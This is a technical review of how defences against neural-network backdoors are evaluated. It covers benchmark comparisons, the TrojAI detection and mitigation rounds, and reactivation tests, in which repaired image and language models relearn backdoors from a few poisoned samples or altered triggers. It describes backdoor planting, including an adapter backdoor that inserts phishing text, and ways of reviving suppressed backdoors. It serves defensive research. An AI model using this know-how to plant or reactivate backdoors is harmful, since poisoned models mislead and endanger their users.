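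Changing the network could matter as much as changing the dataset. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 but about 51% on ViT-B/16, and many other defences also gave their weakest results on the vision transformer. On MNIST, many defences preserved the CA of all three convolutional networks but reduced the transformer's. However, ViT-B/16 gave some of the best results on ImageNet-1K when combined with Metasift, so the weakness isn't general to transformers. More likely, the problem is that researchers developed and tuned most of these defences on convolutional networks.

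### MADS, a score for consistency across datasets

Abad and colleagues propose a number for how much a defence's results vary between datasets, the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For one combination of network, attack and poisoning rate, it is

(1/D)·Σᵢ |ASRᵢ − mean ASR|

where D is the number of datasets and ASRᵢ is the ASR that remains on dataset i. The MADS of a defence is the average of this figure over all combinations. Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 10% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-100 and 85% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 40%, the distances from it are 30, 15 and 45 points, and the score is their average, 30. A lower score means more consistent results.

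A defence can have a MADS near zero, which indicates consistency, and still be poor. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB were the only defences with a MADS near zero. I-BAU's ASR was low on ImageNet-1K because the network had stopped working, and Trap and Replace left a CA of less than 15%. PDB did not finish on ImageNet-1K, so its score appears to rest on the two easier datasets. A defence that did nothing against an attack with an ASR of 100% everywhere would also score zero. MADS therefore has to be read alongside CA and ASR.

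The score also reflects differences in how well the attacks work without a defence. Undefended, Blend's average ASR on ResNet-18 was 100% on MNIST, 51.2% on CIFAR-100 and 84.7% on ImageNet-1K, which gives a MADS of 18. A defence that halved the ASR on every dataset would get a score of 9, even though its proportional effect was the same on each. Measuring the relative fall in ASR would avoid this problem.

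### Repeated runs and running times

Most results in this field come from one run or a few. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times in one setting, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy barely changed between runs for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. A defender who repairs one model can't tell whether its attack success rate is at the high or low end of that range.

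Part of the variation may come from the attack. Wu and colleagues note that repeating an attack with a different random selection of pictures to poison often changes its success considurably, and found that the selection matters more at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%. At 0.5%, only 250 CIFAR-100 pictures carry the trigger, so a small difference between two defences in a single run is very weak evidence that one is better.

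The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing in total, an average of about an hour and a half each. But PDB, AIBD and Compatibility Clustering, which sorts the training data into groups, did not finish within ten hours on the largest dataset. Some ImageNet-1K runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Including preparation and failed attempts, the study used up a year's computing allowance for two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer.

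PDB has no results on ImageNet-1K because it timed out. Unlike a high ASR, a timeout is evidence about how long a defence takes, and leaves open how well it would work if given longer. A hospital that wants to check one important model might gladly wait a week, but the operator of a website that hosts thousands of models could not.

### Ten poisoned models and no clean ones

In the separate detection test, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and checked whether Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN (which some of the same researchers developed) flagged them. The detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors on several networks but missed successful Narcissus backdoors. They did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. Unicorn could not run on MNIST without modification because it requires colour images.

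The paper describes no clean models in this test, so the test measures how many backdoors a detector catches but not how many false alarms it raises. A detector that flagged every model would get a perfect score. Ten models are also too few for a precise estimate. If a detector catches eight of ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%.

Larger collections exist. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) uses 382 clean and 4,320 backdoored models across 12 network designs, built mainly with BackdoorBench's default settings. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses 426 clean and 4,850 backdoored models across 14 designs. Hundreds of clean models are enough to measure false alarms fairly well. However, both papers introduce their own detectors, and the second tests competing methods only on a smaller set because several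 were so slow.

### Are default settings a fair test?

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its inventors' code. A method might do much better with settings chosen for the dataset, and they accept that they probably underestimated several defences, but they call default settings "the only fair (and realistic)" option. Tuning some defences more than others would give those an unfair advantage, and tuning all of them equally would multiply an already large amount of computation. Most inventors also found their settings by experiment and gave no clear rule for choosing them for new cases.

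Dunnett and colleagues add that tuning may not help much in practice, because a defender without the trigger can tune only for clean accuracy. Setting aside some clean pictures for tuning also leaves fewer for the repair.

This reply is convincing when a repair leaves both the CA and the ASR high, because nothing would prompt the defender to change the settings. It is much less convincing for NAD and I-BAU on ImageNet-1K, where anyone who saw the CA fall to 0.1% would discard the result and try again, perhaps with a lower learning rate. In these two cases, the default settings probably do make the methods look worse than they would be with sensible tuning.

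It is hard to say how much better, because settings that preserve CA can also preserve the backdoor. When Wu and colleagues tested NAD on CIFAR-10, a large weight on the attention maps severely reduced CA, while a small one left the Blend backdoor in place. ANP and two other pruning methods were also very sensitive to their settings, but I-BAU was less so.

The ImageNet-1K results therefore show that two repairs fail there without adjustment, but not that every repair must fail. TBAR did work on CLIP classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, although its inventors ran that test and used the real trigger.

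A fairer comparison would give every method the same amount of tuning and only the information a defender has. Researchers could choose the settings on a practice backdoor, as Wu and Wang suggest, and then measure the ASR of the attacker's trigger, which played no part in that choice. BackdoorBench, Dunnett and colleagues, and Abad and colleagues relied mainly on default or published settings, so it is still unknown how well existing repairs would do under this protocol.

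## The TrojAI challenge: tests on models the defenders had not seen

Anyone who tests a defence on BackdoorBench can look up the attack behind each model and adjust the defence's settings until the result improves. In a blind test, developers submit a finished program, and someone else runs it on models they have never seen and sends back a score. TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was a series of such tests. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020, and the US standards institute NIST ran the tests. The final report by Reese and colleagues is dated January 2026.

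### Training, test and holdout models

TrojAI addressed the problem of an organisation that gets a model from someone else and has to decide whether to trust it. For each round, the test team trained a new collection of models for one task, about half of them with backdoors, and usually split it into three sets. The training set was published for the competing teams to develop their detectors on. The test set stayed on NIST's server, where each team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. Teams that submit repeatedly can gradually tune their detectors to the test set, so NIST kept a holdout set to check for that. Over the whole programme, the three sets contained 19,264 models, the largest with nine billion weights.

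Teams submitted each detector as a self-contained software package, which ran on a virtual machine without a network connection. Reese and colleagues explain that they did not send the test models to the teams because people could then have examined the models by hand, and the programme's goal was automatic detection.

This design avoids part of the dispute over default settings, because the developers chose their own settings and had to do so before their detectors were run on the suspect models. They still knew more than most defenders do, because the early training sets gave them about a thousand example models made the same way as the sealed ones. NIST's *mitigation llm instruct oct2024*, the page for a later round on language models, describes that round's sealed models as coming from "an identical generating distribution". A high score therefore shows that a detector works on new models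 of a familiar kind, but a defender facing an unknown attacker would also want to know whether it works on unfamiliar kinds. The test team later made the task harder by publishing fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

The sealed models also cover a tiny part of the range of models the recipe could produce. For the image-classification round of February 2021, the programme's analysts counted about 900 million combinations of the settings they studied, but had about 300 models to analyse.

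### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

A TrojAI detector outputs a probability p that the model has a backdoor. NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, averaged over the test models:

cross-entropy = −[y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that, about 0.345.

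Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If two detectors miss the same backdoored model, one that gives it a 0.4 probability of being backdoored has a cross-entropy of 0.92 for that model, while one that gives it 0.001 has a cross-entropy of 6.9. In August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, so it ranked models clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times what it would have been if the detector had always answered 0.5.

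The teams learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and spent a lot of time on calibration that did not help them tell clean models from backdoored ones. NIST therefore switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. This suited a competition, but a buyer with a single model to check has no others to rank it against and still needs a threshold or a trustworthy probability.

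### Traffic signs with polygons and filters

In the early image-classification rounds, the models classified traffic signs that the test team had pasted onto photographs of streets. The trigger was either a coloured polygon or an Instagram-style photo filter. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model these conditions, the test team also put the trigger on other signs and kept their correct labels.

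These conditions make trigger inversion slow, because the detector has to search pairs of classes when a trigger works only on one class. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built K-Arm, which keeps returning to the labels whose candidate triggers are small and shrinking fast instead of finishing the search for each label. Some randomness in the choice keeps it from abandoning the right label too early. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

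The table gives the best ROC-AUC for trigger inversion in each round and the cross-entropy of the same entry. The last two rounds used object detectors.

| Round | Training models | Test models | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
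| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

These results are better evidence than the small detection test by Abad and colleagues, which described no clean models, because here a detector that flagged every model would score a ROC-AUC of only 0.5. Trigger inversion clearly works on polygon and filter triggers, but it is not reliable enough to decide whether a single important model is backdoored. With a ROC-AUC of 0.91, the detector ranks a random clean model as more suspicious than a random backdoored one about one time in eleven.

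### Why a model's origin matters

On the models from the September 2022 round, where trigger inversion had its weakest result, a simple form of weight analysis achieved a reported ROC-AUC of 0.99. The method uses individual weights as features, keeps the most informative ones and fits a logistic regression to separate clean models from backdoored ones.

Reese and colleagues attribute such differences to how the test team made the models. If the team fine-tunes many models from one public network, their weights stay close to the original's. A detector can subtract the original weights to isolate the change made by fine-tuning, where a backdoor stands out much more. Models trained from scratch start from different random weights, so two clean models may differ from each other more than either differs from a backdoored one, and neurons that do the same job end up in different positions. Trigger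 inversion depends instead on how a model's outputs change with its input, and it worked better on models trained from scratch.

An experiment by the weight classifier's developers supports the part of this explanation about positions. They sorted the values within each block of weights, which removes differences in neuron order but also discards any information that order carries. They tried this on models from a separate 2022 competition, which were trained from random weights, and on TrojAI models, which typically started from pre-trained networks.

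| Models | Starting point | ROC-AUC, unsorted | ROC-AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI September 2022, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI September 2022, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
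| TrojAI September 2022, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped with three of the four groups of models that started from random weights and hurt with all three groups that started from pre-trained networks. So weight analysis can work on models trained from scratch, at least when the defender has a couple of hundred labelled example models with the same architecture and task. If a model was fine-tuned from a well-known public network, the defender can download the original and compare the weights, but a model trained from scratch has no original to compare against.

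### ODSCAN and the object-detection rounds

A trigger in an object detector can change an object's label, remove its box, move the box or add a false one, and it may affect one object or every object of its class. The older scanners could not check so many possible combinations in the time allowed. NIST allowed ten minutes per model in round 10, the object-detection round of August 2022, while adapted versions of existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours.

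ODSCAN, from the same group as K-Arm, finishes in a few hundred seconds:

1. It uses a few clean pictures to pick the pairs of a victim class and a target class that are most likely to be involved in an attack.
2. It stamps a candidate trigger on or near a victim object and adjusts the trigger for a few steps, trying to turn all the detector's candidate boxes to the target class.
3. It keeps the boxes whose confidence in the target class stands out, and continues the search with those alone.
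4. It checks how often the finished trigger works and how confident the detector is in the resulting boxes.

The search considers only polygons, which stops it from spreading a faint pattern over the whole picture. The last step has to check confidence because the success rate alone can't separate clean models from backdoored ones. A patch optimised against a clean detector can work more than 50% of the time, while ODSCAN's reconstruction of a planted trigger often works only 50% to 70% of the time.

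In round 10, ODSCAN came second with a ROC-AUC of 0.951, 1.2% behind a customised version of itself from the same group. In round 13, in February 2023, it came first with 0.926, 21.4% ahead of the next entry. The 21.4% must be a relative difference, since that puts the runner-up at about 0.76, the score another team reports for the round.

ODSCAN notes that round 10 used two architectures and a single dataset, which favoured detectors trained on example models, while round 13 used several of each. This fits the weight classifier's results well, since its ROC-AUC was 0.96 on round 10 and 0.52, near chance, on round 13. Models in both rounds started from pre-trained networks, so a known starting point isn't enough for weight analysis to work. The classifier also needs enough examples of each kind of model, and round 13 provided 121 training models for three architectures, compared with 144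 for two in round 10.

ODSCAN handled this variety, but its design relies on an assumption about the trigger, and the test team used polygons. It did much worse in later experiments with other attacks. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), which introduces a rival detector called DistScan, tested ODSCAN on scene-level attacks. ODSCAN's accuracy was 50% in every configuration, the score it would get by giving every model the same answer if half of them had backdoors. In 18 further settings, covering 360 models and including newer architectures, its mean ROC-AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.87 for DistScan. DistScan's developers ran these tests, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated, but the settings alone are unlikely to explain a fall from above 0.92 to 0.58.

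ODSCAN also needs access to the model's internals. Zeng and colleagues, who built ODPure, consider this impractical when the model runs on a provider's server. ODSCAN only flags models as backdoored and does not repair them. TrojAI's two rounds on repair covered image classifiers and language models, so the programme produced no comparable test of repairs for object detectors.

### Detectors that fitted one round too closely

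NIST later reran the submitted detectors to find out how far they had adapted to the models their developers could see. For the February 2021 round, it ran them on the published training models and both sealed sets. A team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities began with a poor entry. Its next three did very well on the training models and badly on both sealed sets. The fifth did worse than those three on the training models but better on the sealed ones, and was the first to reach the target.

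Teams did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set in the cases NIST examined. They had evidently not used their repeated submissions to tune their methods to the test set, so the leaderboard scores for that round seem reliable.

NIST also tested the detectors from the three rounds between August 2020 and February 2021 on models from the other rounds. All three rounds used similar image classifiers, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer. Even so, detectors that a team from the company ARM and the University of California San Diego built for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models and poorly on those from the rounds before and after it. The Purdue and Rutgers team improved over time, and its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones, perhaps because the team had by then worked on all three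 rounds.

Different teams' detectors made different mistakes, so combining them was useful. For the December 2020 round, the analysts fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams into a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. Its cross-entropy was 0.148, and a forest with only five of the detectors scored almost the same, 0.149. Forests limited to one team's detectors were worse by 0.08 to 0.23 on average. A defender who wants to do this needs labelled models to fit the forest and time to run several detectors.

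### Natural trojans

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. One suspected cause was natural trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted, such as the deer antlers in CIFAR-10. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. Some of the programme's researchers preferred the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that someone intended harm.

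Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory listed the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly labelled as backdoored. These were 7 of 50 clean models in June 2020, 11 of 144 in December 2020, 8 of 72 in the object-detection round of August 2022, and only 1 of 108 in September 2022. In the February 2021 round, the mislabelled models shared strong adversarial training, which means training on deliberately perturbed pictures, even though this was supposed to make clean models easier to tell from backdoored ones. The pattern did not appear in every round, and the researchers did not establish that these models had natural weaknesses.

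They tested for such weaknesses more directly on the September 2022 models by optimising small patches on the traffic signs, as a trigger-inversion detector might. On backdoored models, this search often found the planted backdoor. Among the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% made the model classify the sign as the attacker's target class. After the researchers excluded all patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, the results were similar on clean and backdoored models. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

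They conclude that natural weaknesses exist but are weaker than planted backdoors, and that these weaknesses do not appear to have distorted the programme's scores. This is convincing for the September 2022 round, but in that round most detectors agreed on a false alarm for only one clean model, so the result is weak evidence about the rounds with many false alarms.

Natural triggers were already a substantial cause of false alarms in August 2020, when the models had no adversarial training. Ex-Ray, a method from the group behind K-Arm and ODSCAN, finds the neurons that distinguish ordinary pictures of two classes and the neurons that a suspected trigger affects. If the two groups of neurons largely overlap, the "trigger" is probably just a feature of the target class, such as a deer's antlers. Ex-Ray raised the overall accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

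Some natural weaknesses don't involve a patch. The Johns Hopkins researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer on satellite pictures and found that its error rate on military facilities differed significantly for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. An opponent might exploit such a weakness, but it only changes how often the model is wrong, whereas a backdoor makes the model give an answer the attacker chose.

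### The 2024 mitigation round and the Fidelity score

Discarding a valuable model after finding a backdoor is often impractical, so the programme later turned to repair. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) describes a training set of 288 models for the image-classification mitigation round of June 2024, one more than the final report lists. The sealed test set had 24 models, some clean and some backdoored. Teams could change a model's weights or add a step that processes images while the model is in use.

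NIST ranked the results by a score called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (CA after ÷ CA before)

Suppose a method lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy (CA) from 90% to 81%. It has removed 80% of the attack's success and kept 90% of the accuracy, so its Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Complete removal with no loss of accuracy scores 1, and a method that leaves a backdoored model unchanged scores 0. A clean model has no attack to remove, so the first factor counts as 1 and Fidelity is the fraction of accuracy kept.

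The final report's chapter on mitigation gives results from this round for weight pruning and for two versions of PSMA, a method from the research institute SRI. PSMA is a separate network that compares an incoming picture's activations with those of up to 300 reference pictures. One version rejects suspicious pictures, and the other corrects their activations so that the model can still classify those pictures.

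| Method | ASR after | CA, backdoored models | CA, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

The report's table gives the last score as 0.97, but its text gives 0.94, which is probably right. If half the models were clean, and the ASR and CA were close to 100% beforehand, the scores calculated from the other columns match the reported 0.52 and 0.79 for the first two methods and come to 0.94 for the third.

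On the same assumption, doing nothing would score 0.5, because every clean model would get 1 and every backdoored one 0. Weight pruning did barely better. It weakened the backdoors considerably but also cut the clean models' accuracy by about half.

Reese and colleagues conclude that no one has yet solved the problem of completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance. The results of this round are consistent with that. PSMA came close to a perfect score, but it leaves the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without PSMA is exposed to it. PSMA was also trained using 288 models from the September 2022 round, half of them backdoored with patches, and examples of their triggered pictures, so it may do worse against unfamiliar triggers. It also depends on suitable reference pictures. In a separate test, the remaining ASR rose from 17.8% to 29.0%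 when the reference pictures came from elsewhere.

Two methods and 24 models are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The programme's teams also developed several repairs that change the weights. One of these, SEAM, trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it with correct labels. The chapter gives no Fidelity scores for these repairs in this round, so the data can't show whether any of them would have come closer to complete removal. Even a perfect Fidelity score would not prove complete removal, because the score covers only the triggers that the test team planted.

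The evidence from language models is stronger. In the mitigation round of October 2024, NIST gave each submission an hour of computing time for each of 21 sealed models. In the results that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best of seven entries had a Fidelity of 0.52, and its repaired models still had an average ASR of 66%. Another entry lowered the ASR to 41%, but its models then scored 25%, the same as guessing, on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question.

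## Tests that try to revive a backdoor after removal

A low attack success rate (ASR) after a repair means that the known trigger no longer works, but the weights may still encode most of the backdoor. The repair may have erased the link between the trigger and the target class, or it may have broken only one step in that link, so that a small change restores it.

A reactivation test checks whether a backdoor can be revived after removal. The tester trains the repaired model a little further or alters the triggered images, then measures the attack success rate (ASR) again. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) treats resistance to such tests as a separate security question from low ASR and preserved accuracy.

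These tests can also make a model that never had a backdoor give the target label. Training on enough poisoned pictures will plant a backdoor in a clean model, and an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern computed to mislead a model, can fool most image classifiers. A high attack success rate (ASR) after the test is therefore weak evidence that the original backdoor survived removal, unless a clean model has a much lower ASR on the same test.

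### Retraining on a few poisoned images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, planted backdoors in ResNet-18 networks using CIFAR-10 and then repaired the networks. They trained each repaired network for five more epochs on about 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They gave a clean network the same treatment.

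Four of the repairs, ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST, use only clean pictures. FST resets the network's last layer before fine-tuning. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network against it. For comparison, Min and colleagues added an ideal repair, which trains on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. Two of the attacks are new here. SSBA uses a faint pattern that differs for each picture, and the label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack. Each cell of the table gives the ASR before and after the extra training.

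| Network | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 99.99% | 100% | 96.38% | 99.99% |
| Never backdoored | 0.57% → 0.20% | 0.90% → 8.12% | 0.61% → 1.26% | 0.81% → 1.33% |
| Ideal repair | 0.94% → 1.08% | 3.37% → 4.93% | 0.53% → 2.47% | 0.52% → 0.41% |
| ANP | 4.24% → 100% | 0.30% → 54.93% | 0.44% → 82.74% | 0.92% → 97.92% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% → 100% | 5.77% → 100% | 1.63% → 93.99% | 2.49% → 99.29% |
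| FT-SAM | 2.14% → 100% | 2.01% → 78.93% | 4.80% → 72.20% | 3.14% → 97.91% |
| FST | 0.78% → 100% | 0.81% → 99.87% | 0.63% → 85.53% | 0.41% → 90.36% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08% → 100% | 0.00% → 99.8% | 2.46% → 68.57% | 2.64% → 99.97% |

This is good evidence that the five practical repairs left traces of the backdoor. The repaired networks all had an ASR about as low as that of the network that never had a backdoor, but they relearned the backdoor from a few images and the clean network did not.

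However, a clean network can learn the backdoor too, just more slowly than a repaired one. Min and colleagues kept the number of poisoned pictures small because using ten BadNets pictures instead of five would have significantly raised the clean network's ASR as well. An attacker who can slip pictures into someone's fine-tuning data may therefore gain little from a leftover backdoor, since a few more pictures could create a new one. The test is a better measure of how thorough a repair was than of how dangerous the repaired model is.

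The ideal repair trained the network to answer correctly despite this trigger, so the network's resistance may come partly from that training and not only from the absence of the old link. On Blend, the repaired network resisted the extra training better than the clean network did.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports similar tests on language models whose backdoor sits in an adapter, a small set of added weights. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0% after the repair, and one epoch of training on five poisoned examples raised it to 100%. After the same training, the original model without the adapter stayed at 0%, as did a model with a harmless adapter. With a different backdoor, which inserted Chinese phishing text, the repaired model again reached 100%, but the original model reached 25%.

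*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, on poisoned samples. Models repaired with Fine-Pruning or another pruning method regained a high attack success rate (ASR) after only 50 samples. The ASR rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify, the paper's own method. The comparison doesn't include a model that never had a backdoor, so it doesn't show whether 50 samples would be enough to plant one in a clean model.

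### Walking back toward the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues looked for the reason by mixing the weights of the backdoored network with those of the repaired one:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ_backdoored + t·θ_repaired

The mixture is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored network at t = 0. The attack success rate (ASR) was measured at points in between. With the practical repairs, the backdoor came back early, and the ASR was above 20% once the backdoored network supplied more than half of the mixture. With the ideal repair, the ASR was still at most 2% at that point, and it stayed low until the backdoored network supplied over 80%.

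They conclude that the practical repairs stop too soon. Training ends at the first point where the trigger fails, which is still close to the backdoored network along this line, so a little retraining is enough to restore the backdoor. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is correlational because the ideal repair differs from the others in its training data as well as its final position.

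### Altering the triggered image

Retraining requires access to the weights, which an attacker normally loses once someone else controls the model. Min and colleagues therefore also tested a version that changes only the input. They trained a small network to add a faint, image-specific change to triggered images so that the repaired model's output would match the retrained model's.

The first version of the attack also fooled clean models, so it had found ordinary adversarial perturbations. The next version penalised changes that fooled the ideally repaired network, which stood in for a clean one. Its altered images raised the attack success rate (ASR) on five kinds of repaired CIFAR-10 network by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on a clean network. Changes computed for one repair had an average ASR of 32.1% on networks repaired in other ways.

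The low result on the clean network is weaker support than it seems, because the search had already rejected patterns that worked on a similar network. The result shows that someone can find patterns that fool a repaired network but not a clean one. The same might be possible with two ordinary networks that differ in some other way.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran a larger test of this kind. They searched for one faint pattern, changing each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range, that would make the trigger work again when added to all triggered pictures. In one version they knew the repaired model's weights, and in another they could only send the model pictures and read its scores. The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18, averaged over seven attacks. Before any repair, the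 average was 98.26%.

| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired with Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| Repaired with NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| Repaired with I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| Repaired with SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| Repaired with FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
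| Never backdoored | Not given | 85.00% | 56.98% |

The last row shows that the same search reached an ASR of 85% on models that had no backdoor, so a rise from 2% to 91% on a repaired model may not mean that its backdoor has returned. I-BAU's result with known weights is no higher than the 85% for clean models. When the tester could only send queries, models repaired with SAU were harder to fool than clean ones, perhaps because SAU trains against perturbations.

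The repaired models averaged 93.92% with known weights and 59.93% with queries. These averages include Neural Cleanse, which had left four of the seven backdoors untouched. Without Neural Cleanse, the averages are about 93% and 58%. So on CIFAR-10, the leftover backdoor can account for perhaps eight points with known weights and almost none with queries.

Other datasets and networks showed larger gaps:

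| Network and dataset | Clean, weights known | Repaired, weights known | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

On TinyImageNet, repaired models were fooled nearly twice as often as clean ones when the attacker knew the weights, and about three times as often when the attacker used queries. This is the best evidence here that repaired models keep a specific weakness, though the true gap is somewhat smaller if these averages also include failed repairs.

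Zhu, Liang and Wu also tested patterns computed on models that the attacker had repaired, which requires no access to the victim's model. The average ASR was at least 70% for every repair method. But the FT-SAM figures for this test are identical to the I-BAU figures for the test with known weights, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake. On CLIP, altered triggers raised the average ASR after CleanCLIP from 26.84% to 80.46%, but the main text gives no result for a clean CLIP model to compare this with.

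### Measuring what is left in the activations

Zhu, Liang and Wu also propose a measure that doesn't depend on the model's answers. They pick out the neurons that react most to the trigger in the backdoored model, run triggered pictures through the backdoored, repaired and clean models, and compare the activations of those neurons. With S for the similarity between two models in one layer, the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) is the average over all layers of

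(S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)) ÷ (1 − S(clean, backdoored))

A clean model scores 0, and the backdoored model scores 1 before repair. Repaired models often scored high even when their attack success rate (ASR) was near zero. For most attacks, the models with higher scores were also easier to fool with altered triggers.

Part of this similarity probably arises because a repaired model is an edited copy of the backdoored one, whereas the clean model was trained separately. The repaired model's neurons would probably respond more like the backdoored model's than the clean model's do, even if the repair had removed the backdoor entirely. Running the same comparison on neurons unrelated to the trigger would show how much of the similarity comes from this shared origin.

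### Alternative triggers and the backdoor direction

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues go further and do not use the original trigger. They compare a backdoored network to a hash function, which maps many inputs to few outputs. A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture to 512 features before it chooses a class, so very different pictures can end up with nearly the same features. If the backdoor is a region of feature space that leads to the target class, the attacker's trigger is only one way to reach it, and other patterns can still reach the region after a repair that blocks only that trigger.

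To locate the region, they measured a backdoor direction d from the average difference between the features of pictures with and without the trigger, much as *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* does. For 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and a BadNets backdoor, they moved the features along d without changing the pictures. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features moved 60% of the distance the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

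They then searched for alternative triggers by computing, for each picture, a faint perturbation that makes the target class more likely and pushes the features along d. The next table gives ASR on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The figures before repair come from models with 10% of their training pictures poisoned.

| Attack | Original, before repair | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN |
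|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.30% | 8.92% | 63.38% | 11.73% | 80.88% |
| Blend | 83.98% | 7.86% | 79.11% | 9.44% | 87.48% |
| WaNet | 60.29% | 10.37% | 68.06% | 8.58% | 81.96% |
| Input-Aware | 88.32% | 10.43% | 85.02% | 21.13% | 74.22% |

Chance is about 10% under this paper's counting method, so both repairs had fully disabled the original trigger in nearly every case. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survived and that the alternative triggers activated it.

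That conclusion needs a control that the paper doesn't report, which is to run the search for alternative triggers on clean models. Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original triggers, which scored at chance, as they should. A targeted perturbation can fool a clean model too. In tests by Zhu, Liang and Wu, a single pattern shared by all pictures and limited to 5% of the brightness range had an ASR of 85% on clean models. Abad and colleagues compute a new pattern for every picture, which makes it easier to fool a model, and they allow changes of up to 12.5% in the main experiments. An appendix gives about 3% as the default, and the tables for NAD and BAN don't state which limit applied. Even 3% is often enough to fool a CIFAR-10 network that hasn't been trained against perturbations.

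The backdoor direction, d, can't quite settle this, although it was meant to show that the new patterns work the same way as the old trigger. Moving along d raises the target class's score. Any successful perturbation must also raise that score, so some alignment with d is expected whether or not there is a backdoor. A targeted search that ignored d succeeded about as often as the search guided by d. On BadNets with CIFAR-10, the success rates were 99.89% and 99.78%, respectively. The perturbations from the unguided search were somewhat less aligned with d, though the paper describes the two searches' alignment as similar.

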